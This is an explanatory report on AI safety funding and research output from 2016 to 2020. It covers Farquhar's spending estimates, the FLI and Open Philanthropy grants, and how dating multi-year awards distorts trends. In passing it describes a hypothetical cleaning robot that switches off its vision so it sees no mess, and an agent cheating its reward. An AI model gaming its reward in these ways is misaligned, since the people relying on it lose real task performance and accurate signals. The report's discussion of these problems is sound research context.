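# AI safety funding and neural-network safety papers, 2016 to 2020: what the data sources show

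## The field around 2016 and what has to be measured

AI safety is research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, especially the harm that could follow if people lost control of systems more capable than themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that would design still better machines and leave human intelligence behind, but organised research began only in the 2000s and stayed tiny until the middle of the 2010s. Between 2016 and 2020 the field gained large donors, university centres and teams inside the leading AI companies. No statistical office recorded this growth, so anyone tracing it has to rely on volunteers' reviews, grant databases, newsletters and bibliographies, whose compilers each defined the field in their own way.

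Two organisations did almost all AI safety work in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an estimate of the field's spending. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and by 2014 worked mainly on mathematics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the other, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at the University of Oxford in 2005. It mainly studied large questions about humanity's prospects and also did some technical work.

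Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and new organizations soon entered the field. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started that year and in 2015 gave out research grants from a donation by Elon Musk. OpenAI, a laboratory that Musk, Sam Altman and others launched in December 2015, set out to build advanced AI and also employed safety researchers. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, formed its own safety team. In 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. The foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area the same year, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

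AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations with explicit safety programmes in 2016, but the teams were small. MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows at the end of the year. DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had just joined, and OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's in-house deep-learning group, had between 0.5 and 1.5. The company figures are based on anecdote. In a field this small, a few people changing jobs can change the totals. Several prominent researchers had left non-profit and academic posts for DeepMind and OpenAI, and because companies pay much more, measured spending rose without the amount of research necessarily rising as much.

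### Agent foundations and neural-network safety research

MIRI's main line of work was agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making, which is largely independent of any particular way of building AI. For example, in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) used a version of the prisoner's dilemma to explain why decision theory was unfinished. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper's version, a computer program plays against a perfect copy of itself. Neither program can physically affect the other, so a program using standard causal reasoning treats its opponent's move as fixed and defects. But the two programs must make the same move, and a program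 that took this into account would cooperate.

How to state that reasoning in general is an open research question. Asking what would happen if a deterministic program cooperated means imagining that it does something it will not do, then deciding what else would change. Perfect copies of the program should change too, but it is much less clear whether an opponent should change if it runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time. The problem is the same whether or not the program is a neural network.

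Neural-network safety research starts from systems that exist. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) became the best-known list of safety questions for machine learning, and it illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. One question is how to keep the robot from switching off its own vision if it earns its reward when it sees no mess.

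Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took up a related question and tested an answer. Can a network learn a task when nobody knows how to write down the goal as a formula? They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent's behaviour, and asked which was better. One network learned to predict these choices by giving every moment of behaviour a numerical reward. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the basic model puts the probability that a person prefers the first clip at

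exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

so that a lead of one point corresponds to a preference about 73% of the time. A second network, which chose the agent's actions, trained to collect as much of the predicted reward as it could. With between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback the agents learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks without access to the true score, and about an hour was enough for a new trick such as a backflip.

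A mathematician can work on the copy problem with pen and paper, but Christiano and colleagues needed simulators, computing power, people who could train networks and paid contractors to judge the clips. This is one reason to suspect that money mattered more to their kind of research. Some technical work on safety was of neither kind, such as mathematical models of a robot learning what a person wants, which used no neural network and had little connection to MIRI's programme. A fall in the share of agent foundations papers therefore does not prove that papers on neural networks increased.

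### Why the turn to deep learning came when it did

Deep learning broke through in 2012, when a neural network far outperformed older methods at recognising images. Safety researchers took it up some years later. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes safety work before 2014 as largely theoretical and says empirical work grew after that. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) dates a partial shift towards empirical work to when OpenAI was starting up and Open Philanthropy was becoming active, and treats *Concrete Problems*, from June 2016, as an early step. These dates put the gap at roughly two to four years, and people offer four main explanations for it.

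Lack of money is the simplest explanation. Two small non-profits could not have hired many machine-learning researchers at the salaries companies paid, and there was nobody else to do the hiring. Burden and colleagues attribute the later growth partly to funding and new talent, but they also say that the success of deep learning helped attract the funding.

Others point to the theoretical outlook of the people already in the field. AI Impacts described MIRI's research agenda as putting little emphasis on deep learning, which was a deliberate choice. In the revised version of that agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein argued that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come before the application. They compared their task to computer chess, where Claude Shannon described an ideal player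 that searches a tree of possible moves and so gave later programmers the concepts they needed to justify their shortcuts.

The same document also supports a different explanation, that the technology was too immature. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems would be "difficult if not impossible" to begin without working designs for them. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the problems on their own list may have received so little study for a similar reason. Harmful side effects are more likely in complex surroundings, and an agent may need to be fairly sophisticated before it can cheat its reward in a dangerous way. According to Ngo, however, Paul Christiano argued against the view that meaningful work is impossible until people know more about what powerful AI will look like.

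The last explanation is a shortage of researchers who both understood machine learning and cared about the risks of advanced AI, in which case a larger grant would have gone unspent. AI Impacts noted that if the new centres hired slowly in 2017, this would limit spending despite their grants, and called for more work to develop senior researchers who could carry the *Concrete Problems* agenda forward.

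The word "delay" implies that safety researchers should have engaged with mainstream machine learning sooner, which is disputed. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, another essay from 2026, Ngo calls the push by Open Philanthropy and others to engage with the field's concepts a significant mistake. On that view, the early theorists were right to keep their distance. Studying the timing doesn't require settling this disagreement. Of the four explanations, money is the easiest to check against records, because it can explain a paper only if somebody had it, or could count on it, before the work was done.

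### Award, spending and publication

Checking that order requires knowing which date a record gives. The award date is the day a funder commits the money. The recipient spends it later on salaries and bills, and the resulting papers have their own publication dates.

Suppose that in November 2016 a foundation awards a university centre a three-year grant of $3 million. The centre has to recruit first, so the grant runs from July 2017 to June 2020, and the centre spends it evenly over that period. Its researchers publish six papers, the first in 2018 and the last in 2021, after the grant has ended.

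| Year | Awarded | Spent | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $3.0 million | – | – |
| 2017 | – | $0.5 million | – |
| 2018 | – | $1.0 million | 1 |
| 2019 | – | $1.0 million | 2 |
| 2020 | – | $0.5 million | 2 |
| 2021 | – | – | 1 |

A chart of awards would show a boom in 2016 followed by a collapse, while a chart of spending would show a modest rise and a plateau in 2018 and 2019. Counting in calendar years, the average paper comes out one year after the average dollar is spent and three and a half years after the award. Because many grants overlap, it is easy to compare the papers of 2019 with the awards of 2019, even though those awards paid for hardly any of those papers.

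AI Impacts faced this problem with FLI's grants and chose to date the money by when the work was done. It assumed that recipients of the 2015 awards spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later, partly because money takes months to pass through a university's administration. A $3 million award from 2015 would therefore appear as $1.11 million in 2016, $0.93 million in 2017 and $0.96 million afterwards. The percentages came from aggregate data and would be wrong for many individual grants. Some recipients also did the work before the money reached them.

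Grant databases omit safety research that companies fund themselves. DeepMind, for example, paid its safety researchers out of its own budget, but bibliographies still include their papers. A comparison of grants with papers will therefore include some papers that no grant funded.

Publication dates are also ambiguous because a text can appear more than once. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the agenda on 23 December 2014. MIRI later revised and retitled the agenda, which came out again as a book chapter, Soares and Fallenstein (2017), in January 2017. The agenda therefore comes before Open Philanthropy's entry into the field if it is dated by first appearance, but after it if dated by formal publication.

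### What counts as a neural-network safety paper

A neural-network safety paper is a technical safety paper whose methods, experiments or analysis concern trained neural networks. "Technical" means that it deals with the design or understanding of AI systems, rather than with forecasting, governance and strategy, which some bibliographers call meta safety. The definition includes analysis to cover papers like *Concrete Problems*, which proposes experiments for others to run and discusses the weaknesses of modern learning systems at length. Both the safety criterion and the neural-network criterion produce hard cases.

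Adversarial examples are inputs altered very slightly so that a network misreads them, such as a picture that still looks like a panda to a person but that the network labels a gibbon. A paper on them is plainly about trained networks, but if it was written only to make image recognition more reliable, with no thought of advanced AI, it does not count as AI safety here, because the definition depends on what the research is meant to prevent. AI Impacts followed a similar rule when counting money and left out people who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. A compiler who sorts by topic could reasonably include such a paper, since robustness to unfamiliar inputs is one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed. The choice substantially affects the totals, because mainstream machine-learning researchers wrote a great many papers on adversarial examples in these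 years, and few of them had any connection with safety donors.

The opposite difficulty arises with a paper on value learning, the problem of getting a system to work out what people want, that tests its method only in a small grid world, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. Such a paper is clearly about safety, but it may not involve a neural network. On a board with a few dozen squares, a program can keep its estimate of the value of each move in a simple table. A paper that does this is technical safety research but not neural-network safety research, even if its authors hope that the method will one day work in large networks. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which presents a set of test environments from DeepMind, uses similar boards but counts as neural-network safety research because its experiments concern trained networks. It tested deep reinforcement-learning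 agents and found that they performed very poorly on the safety problems. A compiler who reads only titles and abstracts will often be unable to tell the two kinds of paper apart.

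## The 2017 estimate of spending by year

Seb Farquhar measured the AI safety field by its funding partly because he found funding more objective and easier to assess than research output. Adding up budgets does not require deciding whether a paper concerns a neural network. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to decide how to do good, published his estimate on 1 February 2017, and AI Impacts republished it later that month.

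Farquhar put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. That is growth of 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016, followed by a forecast of 60%. His breakdown by type of work, in millions of dollars, has a lower total for 2017:

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
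| Technical, companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | not given |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The two totals for 2017 differ mainly because of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Farquhar had no 2017 budget for CFAR, so he left nearly all of its spending out of the breakdown but assumed $1 million for it in a chart. About $0.4 million of the difference remains unexplained. He counted almost nothing for CFAR in earlier years, although it spent $920,000 in 2015. The $9.09 million total, which leaves out most of CFAR's spending, is therefore the better one to compare with 2016, and it implies growth of 39%.

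Farquhar's published table also swaps the ethics and outreach rows, which the version above corrects. His entries for individual organisations list $0.5 million each for Carnegie Mellon University and Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence under ethics. These are the largest 2017 sums in either category.

Nearly all the growth in 2015 came from MIRI, whose budget rose by $0.7 million, and from companies, whose spending went from nothing to $0.7 million. In 2016 the largest increase was in technical research at universities, which went from nothing to $1.22 million. MIRI's spending kept rising, but its share of technical spending fell from 100% in 2014 to 70% in 2015 and 39% in 2016. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his figures imply 61%.

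### What Farquhar counted

Farquhar started from projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field pointed out to him. He left out policy work on the near-term effects of AI. His itemised list has 45 entries, several of them for the same university, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that more than 50 organisations had safety programmes.

When an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the share of its budget spent on safety from its mix of projects. For example, a centre with a budget of $1 million and five projects of similar size, one of them on AI safety, would add $200,000 to the estimate.

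Regranted money could be counted more than once. Musk and Open Philanthropy gave money to FLI, which then awarded $1.5 million to a new strategy centre at FHI. Adding up the donations, FLI's grants and FHI's budget would count some of that money three times. Farquhar counted the centre once, as an FHI project, but warned that he might not have caught every such case. He may have counted MIRI's FLI grant twice, since he listed MIRI's whole 2016 budget of $1.75 million and then added $0.09 million for the grant.

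Farquhar counted money in the year the work was done. If he had counted the FLI grants in the year they were awarded, the total would have been about $9.5 million in 2015 and $4.3 million in 2016, and funding would have appeared to fall by more than half in a year when research expanded.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

FLI's grants account for about $2.3 million of the 2016 spending, more than a third of the total, and for nearly all the technical research at universities. The programme grew out of a conference FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, after which Musk promised $10 million. Nearly 300 teams applied, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

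Even the size of the programme is uncertain. The announcement gave about $7 million. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, but the 37 awards it lists add up to $6.7 million. A later FLI web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to pay it out evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover.

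Little of this money went to projects that were plainly about neural networks. Only one of the 37 titles mentions a deep network, "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong", a $121,642 project at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Titles are a rough guide, but Open Philanthropy also found deep learning somewhat under-represented. It suspected that small budgets were part of the reason, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants withdrew. Many of the three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy later noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. The *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees, and its publication list ranges from the legal liability of autonomous systems to the mathematics of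 hash functions.

Farquhar applied his assumed schedule, which starts with 37% in 2016, to nearly all the teams. He treated the strategy centre at FHI separately and assigned it $0.13 million in 2015 and $0.5 million in each of 2016 and 2017. He left out three of the 37 grants, two on autonomous weapons and AI policy and one on the future of work.

The annual reports of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can be used to check this schedule, because they give its total spending and the percentage that went to AI research. The *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), for instance, gives total spending of $2 million, with 61% going to AI research.

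| Year | Paid by FLI for AI research | Share of $7.1 million | Farquhar's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.58 million | 36% | 0% |
| 2016 | $2.18 million | 31% | 37% |
| 2017 | $1.22 million | 17% | 31% |
| Later | the remainder | 16% | 32% |

Farquhar's percentages almost exactly match FLI's payments delayed by a year. He described this allowance for university administration as slight, but a full year is probably too long. Kumar expected most projects to start by September 2015. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Katja Grace (2015) planned to use her project's $49,310 grant over the twelve months from that September. Her plan puts about a third of the money in 2015 and the rest in 2016, while Farquhar's schedule puts most of it in 2017 or later.

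The lag affects the growth rates. If the teams on the common schedule had instead spent their grants evenly over 36 months from September 2015, about $0.5 million would move into 2015, and growth would be 118% in 2015 and 67% in 2016, instead of 87% and 100%. Spending would still rise more than threefold over the two years, but the exact doubling in 2016 depends on the lag assumed for university paperwork.

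### Pricing company researchers

Farquhar had no budgets for the companies' safety teams, so he estimated their spending from staff time. He talked to some of the researchers, and to others outside the companies, about how much time each person spent on safety. He then multiplied the equivalent number of full-time researchers by $300,000, which he assumed was the yearly cost of each one to a company, including overheads and computing power.

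His range of "0.5-1.5" full-time equivalents for OpenAI and Google Brain applies to each company, not to both together, because in separate entries he guessed half a researcher at Google Brain and one and a half at OpenAI.

| Company | Researchers, end of 2016 | Yearly cost at $300,000 each | Farquhar's 2016 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 3 to 4 | $0.9–1.2 million | $1.00 million |
| OpenAI | 1.5 | $0.45 million | $0.45 million |
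| Google Brain | 0.5 | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
| Total | 5 to 6 | $1.5–1.8 million | $1.60 million |

These sums are what the teams would cost over a full year at their December size. The companies spent less than that during 2016, since most of DeepMind's team had only just joined. Suppose one person worked at DeepMind throughout 2016 and three more started on 1 December. Together they would have worked 1 + 3/12 = 1.25 years, at a cost of $375,000. Using that figure instead of $1 million lowers the field's growth in 2016 from 100% to 81%. The 2015 figures have a similar fault. Farquhar estimated OpenAI's spending at $0.15 million, or half a year of one researcher's time, although the laboratory only launched that December.

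The figure of $300,000 per person was probably too low for DeepMind. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) puts DeepMind's staff and related costs for 2016 at £104.7 million, or $137 million. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in late 2017 that headcount had doubled to 700 in twelve months, according to eFinancialCareers (2019), which implies about 350 people in late 2016. Dividing the costs by 350 gives $391,000 per person, excluding a separate £41.1 million fee for things like buildings and computer systems. This average covers all staff, and safety researchers may have cost more or less.

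OpenAI's cost per employee looks lower, at about $212,000. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* reported that OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, and the journalist Mike Brown reported that it had 52 employees. Anyone who joined partway through the year lowers that average. A later survey, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, refined the method by multiplying each team's size by the average wage, then doubling the result to allow for other costs.

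Any such method counts a researcher's move to a higher-spending employer as growth. Farquhar noted that a lightly funded researcher who left a non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his model. If the non-profit had spent $30,000 a year on that person and did not hire a replacement, measured spending would rise by $270,000, about 8% of the field's 2015 total, with no change in the number of researchers. The tenfold gap is extreme, since MIRI's budget already came to $250,000 per research fellow. Farquhar also allowed that a researcher might be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, in which case the extra spending would reflect a real gain.

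### Growth before Open Philanthropy's large grants

Spending nearly quadrupled between 2014 and 2016, but little of the increase can be traced to Open Philanthropy. The foundation supplied about a sixth of the money for FLI's 2015 round, which comes to roughly $0.4 million of the field's spending in 2016. CHAI, which received one of the foundation's first large grants, accounts for only $0.05 million that year. The foundation may also have funded part of MIRI's budget. Most of the early growth came from Musk's donation, the companies' own budgets and MIRI's other supporters.

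Farquhar classed DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain and CHAI as working on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Their combined spending rose from $0.70 million in 2015 to $1.65 million in 2016, or from 30% to 35% of total technical spending. Companies provided all but $0.05 million of the 2016 figure. At $300,000 per person, the increase amounts to about three people, most of whom arrived too late to have produced much that year. These rough figures suggest that a few hiring decisions at AI companies did more than grants to start neural-network safety research.

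### The forecast for 2017

Farquhar called his 2017 figures a very loose guess. About four-fifths of the growth he forecast, not counting CFAR, came from four university groups: FHI, CHAI, the Cambridge centre and Carnegie Mellon. He had not interviewed the centres about whether they could expand that fast. He also left out the next round of FLI grants and a new centre under the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, which would have raised the forecast.

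*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* used Farquhar's forecast of about $9 million as its figure for 2017, so it provides no independent check. The forecast included about $2 million of spending by grantees of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), but FLI's accounts show that it paid out only $1.22 million for AI research that year. Grantees may have covered the difference with money left over from 2016.

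He also thought the next FLI round might come in time to fund existing grantees' new projects. FLI opened the competition only in December 2017, and its *2018 Annual Report* (2019) dates the awards to July 2018. The round gave $2 million to ten projects, and only two of their leaders, Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans, had led projects in the first round. Most of the original teams could therefore get money to carry them on to new projects only from other funders.

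A figure for 2020 provides a looser test of the 2017 estimate. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a guide for people choosing a career, puts spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million that year. If spending had grown at a constant rate from Farquhar's 2016 total to that level, it would have risen 66% a year and reached about $10.9 million in 2017. This is close to his estimate of $10.5 million, but the two sources may define the field differently, and growth was unlikely to be steady when a single new centre could add half a million dollars.

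## Grant databases and the problem of multi-year awards

Funders' lists of their own grants are the most detailed evidence on AI safety funding for the years after Farquhar's forecast. Open Philanthropy gave far more than any other donor, so its grants largely determine the shape of any chart of this funding. Its database lists the full amount of each award at the award date, even when the recipient has five years to spend it.

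### What the grant records contain

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and announced that its programme areas had become funds open to other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

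An entry in Open Philanthropy's grant database has four main fields: focus area, recipient, amount and award date. The entry for the foundation's largest AI award of the period, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the centre's name, $55,000,000 and January 2019. The five-year term appears only in the text underneath, so anyone who copies just the fields loses it. The Hewlett Foundation's record of a $2 million grant to the same centre, *Georgetown University*, has a separate field for the term, which was 24 months.

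Open Philanthropy assigns the focus area itself. The label covers forecasting, law and national security as well as technical research, and no field separates them. The recipient's name also may not show whose work a grant supports. Open Philanthropy gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that provides staff and services to university groups, for its work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy also sent AI Impacts $100,000 through MIRI.

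Entries can change years after the award. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* now lists $11,955,246, a figure from an April 2024 update. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists MIRI's February 2019 award as $2,112,500, while Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists $2,652,500. A later increase or a copying error would explain the difference. Pages also move, and according to Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy*, the old address of a 2019 MIRI grant page now leads to Coefficient Giving's general page on its funds.

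The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller than Open Philanthropy. Its median AI safety grant is about $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The Centre for Effective Altruism set up the fund in 2017 to pool donations, and its managers announce grants in rounds, usually with written reasons. The fund also supports work on pandemics and other long-term risks, so outsiders have to decide which grants concern AI. The *Timeline of AI safety* puts the AI share at about half in two of the three 2019 rounds and a quarter in the other, or roughly $0.8 million of the $1.8 million total. In 2020 the managers made one grant to an anonymous PhD student.

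The two funders' decisions were not always independent. Nick Beckstead ran the Long-Term Future Fund until 2018, and one of his last grants was $488,994 to MIRI. He was also the investigator for Open Philanthropy's 2017 award to MIRI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. It combines the judgements of several evaluators and publishes the grants they recommend. In the first half of 2020 it gave about $1.8 million, of which around $1.2 million went to AI work. The fund's records begin in 2019, but Tallinn had given about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017, and that grantmaking moved to the new fund in August 2019. A chart based only on the fund's records would therefore make him look like a new donor in 2019.

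Vipul Naik and Issa Rice tried to bring such records together on the Donations List Website, which lists donors, recipients and donations, including those by individuals. Naik describes the site as "preliminary, un-vetted" in *Donation history*. Its compilers assign each donation a cause area, and most pages let readers filter by it. Recipients' pages lack this filter because most recipients work on only one cause, according to the *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback*. That assumption is a poor fit for FHI, which also studied biological and other risks. The site can also compare the money an adviser claims to have influenced with the donations on record, but only where someone has entered the adviser's claim.

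### Open Philanthropy's entry into the field

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI risk predates its large grants. Two of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, suggested research areas for GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, published in August 2015. The areas included getting learning algorithms to acquire values and improving their calibration (how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy). Both advisers also helped write *Concrete Problems*, which came out ten months later. The foundation's first AI award, which GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains, added money to the 2015 grant round.

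On 6 May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. The largest resulting grant, awarded in August, gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* explains the reasoning. Stuart Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and long-term support would help him recruit. He thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The award averaged $1.1 million a year, less than his estimate for even the first year. Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

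Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* records a $500,000 grant to MIRI with an award date of August 2016, but MIRI (2016) announced the money on 6 September as support for the coming year. It was the largest grant MIRI had received up to then.

Open Philanthropy arranged an extensive review of five of MIRI's papers or results on agent foundations, then made the grant despite "strong reservations" about the research. According to an abstract of the grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support*, the technical advisers agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They also thought other research directions had more potential to reduce the risk. The arguments in MIRI's favour included its early statement of the value alignment problem and the chance that its research would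 improve. The field's largest donor was therefore sceptical of agent foundations at this point, partly because deep learning might succeed.

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in general support, more than four times everything it had awarded for AI in 2016. In October it renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years. An outside machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants to others by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

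The $55 million award of January 2019 paid to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence community. CSET advises policymakers on security and new technology, starting with AI. Open Philanthropy said the award was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation.

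### Commitments by year

The table adds up the awards that can be traced through the foundation's grant pages and the *Timeline of AI safety*, whose compilers left out some small grants. The sums for 2015 to 2019 are therefore minimums.

| Year | Main recipients, in millions of dollars | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute 1.2 | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | CHAI 5.6, MIRI 0.5, George Mason University 0.3, Electronic Frontier Foundation 0.2 | $6.6 million |
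| 2017 | OpenAI 30, MIRI 3.75, Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms 2.4, FHI 2.0, UCLA law school 1.5, BERI 0.4, Yale 0.3 | $40.4 million |
| 2018 | Ought 0.5, Oxford 0.4, AI Impacts 0.1 | $1.1 million, plus seven PhD fellowships |
| 2019 | CSET 55, MIRI 2.7, PhD fellowships 2.3, Ought 1.0, BERI 1.0, CHAI 0.2 | $62.1 million |
| 2020 | MIRI 7.7, PhD fellowships 2.3, Ought 1.6, others | about $19 million |

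The 2020 total comes from the pseudonymous author Larks, who wrote a yearly review of AI safety organisations for donors. Larks counted 21 AI grants that year and estimated the foundation's AI giving at about $19 million, which may include some relevant grants under other labels. For 2019 Larks found four AI grants, one of them the $55 million for CSET, but at least seven awards date from that year. They include two to BERI and the $200,000 that Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists for students and postdoctoral researchers.

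On these figures, funding dropped by about 97% in 2018, rose more than fiftyfold in 2019 and fell by 69% in 2020. Including the missing fellowship money for 2018 would reduce these swings only slightly. Two awards, to OpenAI and CSET, make up about two-thirds of the six-year total.

### Spreading the awards over their terms

The simplest correction is to divide each award evenly over its term. CSET's $55 million becomes $11 million a year from 2019 to 2023. MIRI's $3.75 million award ran for 36 months. If it started in October 2017, it becomes $0.31 million in 2017, $1.25 million a year in 2018 and 2019, and $0.94 million in 2020.

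These two changes are enough to reverse the trend at the end of the period. Without CSET's lump sum, the 2019 total falls from $62.1 million to $19.4 million:

62.1 − 55 + 11 + 1.25 ≈ 19.4.

The 2020 total rises from $19 million to $30.9 million:

19 + 11 + 0.94 ≈ 30.9.

A fall of 69% has become a rise of 60%.

That rise is misleading too, because other large awards are still counted in a single year. The last column below spreads the six largest awards in the table over their terms, starting in the month of each award. These are the awards to CSET, OpenAI and CHAI, and MIRI's awards of 2017, 2019 and 2020. MIRI's two later awards ran for two years each. The three-year term used for OpenAI is an assumption.

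| Year | By award date | CSET and MIRI's 2017 award spread | Six largest awards spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | $6.6 million | $1.5 million |
| 2017 | $40.4 million | $36.9 million | $16.4 million |
| 2018 | $1.1 million | $2.3 million | $13.4 million |
| 2019 | $62.1 million | $19.4 million | $29.1 million |
| 2020 | $19.0 million | $30.9 million | $30.9 million |

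The sharp fall in 2018 shrinks to a drop of about a fifth, some of which is due to the missing fellowship money. Funding roughly doubles in 2019 and then levels off. The remaining $11.3 million of 2020 awards still counts entirely toward 2020, although the fellowships alone covered five years, so the true figure for 2020 may be no higher than for 2019.

The result depends on using the correct term for each award. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists CHAI's first award as lasting two years instead of five. Using a two-year term would raise CHAI's share from $1.1 million to $2.8 million a year and make the support appear to end in 2018.

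When a few awards dominate, annual totals are also sensitive to award dates. If Open Philanthropy had approved its grant to CSET a month earlier, the peak by award date would fall in 2018, and 2019 would look like a year of low funding. CHAI's renewal for about $12 million came in January 2021. If it had come a month earlier, it would have raised the 2020 total by more than 60%.

Dividing an award evenly across its years gives only a guess at annual spending. CSET probably spent less than $11 million in 2019 and more later, because a new think tank has to hire its staff. Open Philanthropy made further awards in 2021, and CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, an average of over $14 million a year.

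### Technical and policy money

The award to CSET made up 89% of the foundation's AI commitments in 2019, but it paid for policy analysis, so it can't explain a rise in technical papers. The other awards that year, worth $7.1 million in total, all went to technical groups or to PhD students in machine learning.

For 2020, MIRI, Ought and the new PhD fellows account for at least $11.6 million, so technical commitments rose by at least 62% while the total fell by 69%. But all of the visible increase came from MIRI's larger award. Without MIRI, the traceable technical awards fell from $4.5 million to $3.9 million, though some of the other 2020 grants may have been technical too.

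In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, so it is hard to tell what kind of research its money funded after that. Its budget still appears in the grant records, but much of the resulting work would not appear in a count of papers. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided $1.46 million of the 2020 award, so not all of it came from Open Philanthropy's main donors.

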